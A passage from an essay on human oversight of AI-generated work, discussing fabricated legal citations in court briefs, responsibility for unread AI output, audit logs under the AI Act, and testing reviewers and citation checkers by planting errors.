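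This description doesn't fit most lawyers who file fake citations well, since they chose to use the AI and could have read the cases. It better fits people who represent themselves, who account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries that Vaquill counted. Many of them cannot afford the commercial databases that lawyers use. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains that under a model rule in New York, anyone who files a document, lawyer or not, certifies that they have reviewed it. Free tools such as those in Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) help, but Liu and colleagues found that free databases lack some cases and many page numbers.

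A doctor or programmer with far more AI output than they have time to read can be formally responsible for all of it but have little control over it. The employer who set the workload may be better placed to prevent errors.

### Review after the event

Making someone responsible can still improve checking. In the 2000 accountability experiment, students who had to answer for their performance made fewer errors. When someone is responsible, a court can also question them and a client can sue them. Firms that expect to pay for mistakes have a reason to hire more reviewers or buy better tools.

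Another reply to Green and Elish is that visible evidence lets others review the work later, even if the overseer did not. The citations in *Leiske* and *Fletcher* worked well for this, since anyone with access to the cases could confirm that the briefs were wrong.

A later review can prevent immediate harm only if it happens before someone acts on the document. In *Leiske*, the opponents exposed the errors before the judge ruled, so she could disregard the false law. Court procedure gave them time to read the brief, but they had to do work that the signer should have done. When a doctor signs a note with the wrong dose, a nurse may give the drug within minutes. A link to the recording of the consultation can later prove that the note was wrong, but it protects that patient only if someone opens it before the nurse gives the drug. Later review can still protect other patients if the hospital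 uses it to fix the cause.

Evidence that an answer was wrong also doesn't show how carefully anyone checked it. Will could tell from the cases that the brief was false, but she had to order the lawyer to explain under oath who had entered the prompts, which verification tools they had used and whether any lawyer had read the cited text. In *Fletcher*, the judges searched several legal databases for the inaccurate summaries that the lawyer blamed, but found none.

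The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and organisations must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. For remote identification systems, the logs must identify the people who verified each match. These logs can show who was responsible, but not whether they compared the faces carefully or clicked "confirm" at once.

### Testing whether people check

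An organisation that wants to show that its oversight works could start by logging which evidence people open, when they open it and what they change afterwards. Reviewers could use the log to identify people who approve claims without opening any evidence, but not those who open everything and still miss the contradiction, as some students did in the life-support experiments.

The organisation can test whether people catch errors by planting some. The US Transportation Security Administration does this with airport bag screeners. Its Threat Image Projection software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener spots them. When a screener flags one, the software reveals that the weapon was not real. This feedback may also keep people alert, as seeing the aid fail seemed to do for the life-support students.

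Liu and colleagues tested software that checks legal citations, using the same principle as Anthropic's test with dangerous commands. They planted errors in excerpts from real briefs, such as nonexistent cases and altered quotations, and added some false case descriptions written by AI. For every 100 errors, a checker built on GPT-5 caught about 84 but also raised about 120 false alarms. Claude Code, using Opus 4.8, caught about 63 and raised about 20 false alarms. A law firm could give its own lawyers the same test to learn whether they or the software miss more errors.

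Errors planted to test a firm's checking have to resemble real ones. A lawyer who spots every nonexistent case may still fail to notice that a real case does not support the argument, so a test with only fake cases would make the firm's checking look better than it is.

It takes many trials to measure a reviewer's detection rate reliably. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. At two planted errors a month, reaching 50 would take more than two years, so most employers could measure a whole team much sooner than they could measure one person.
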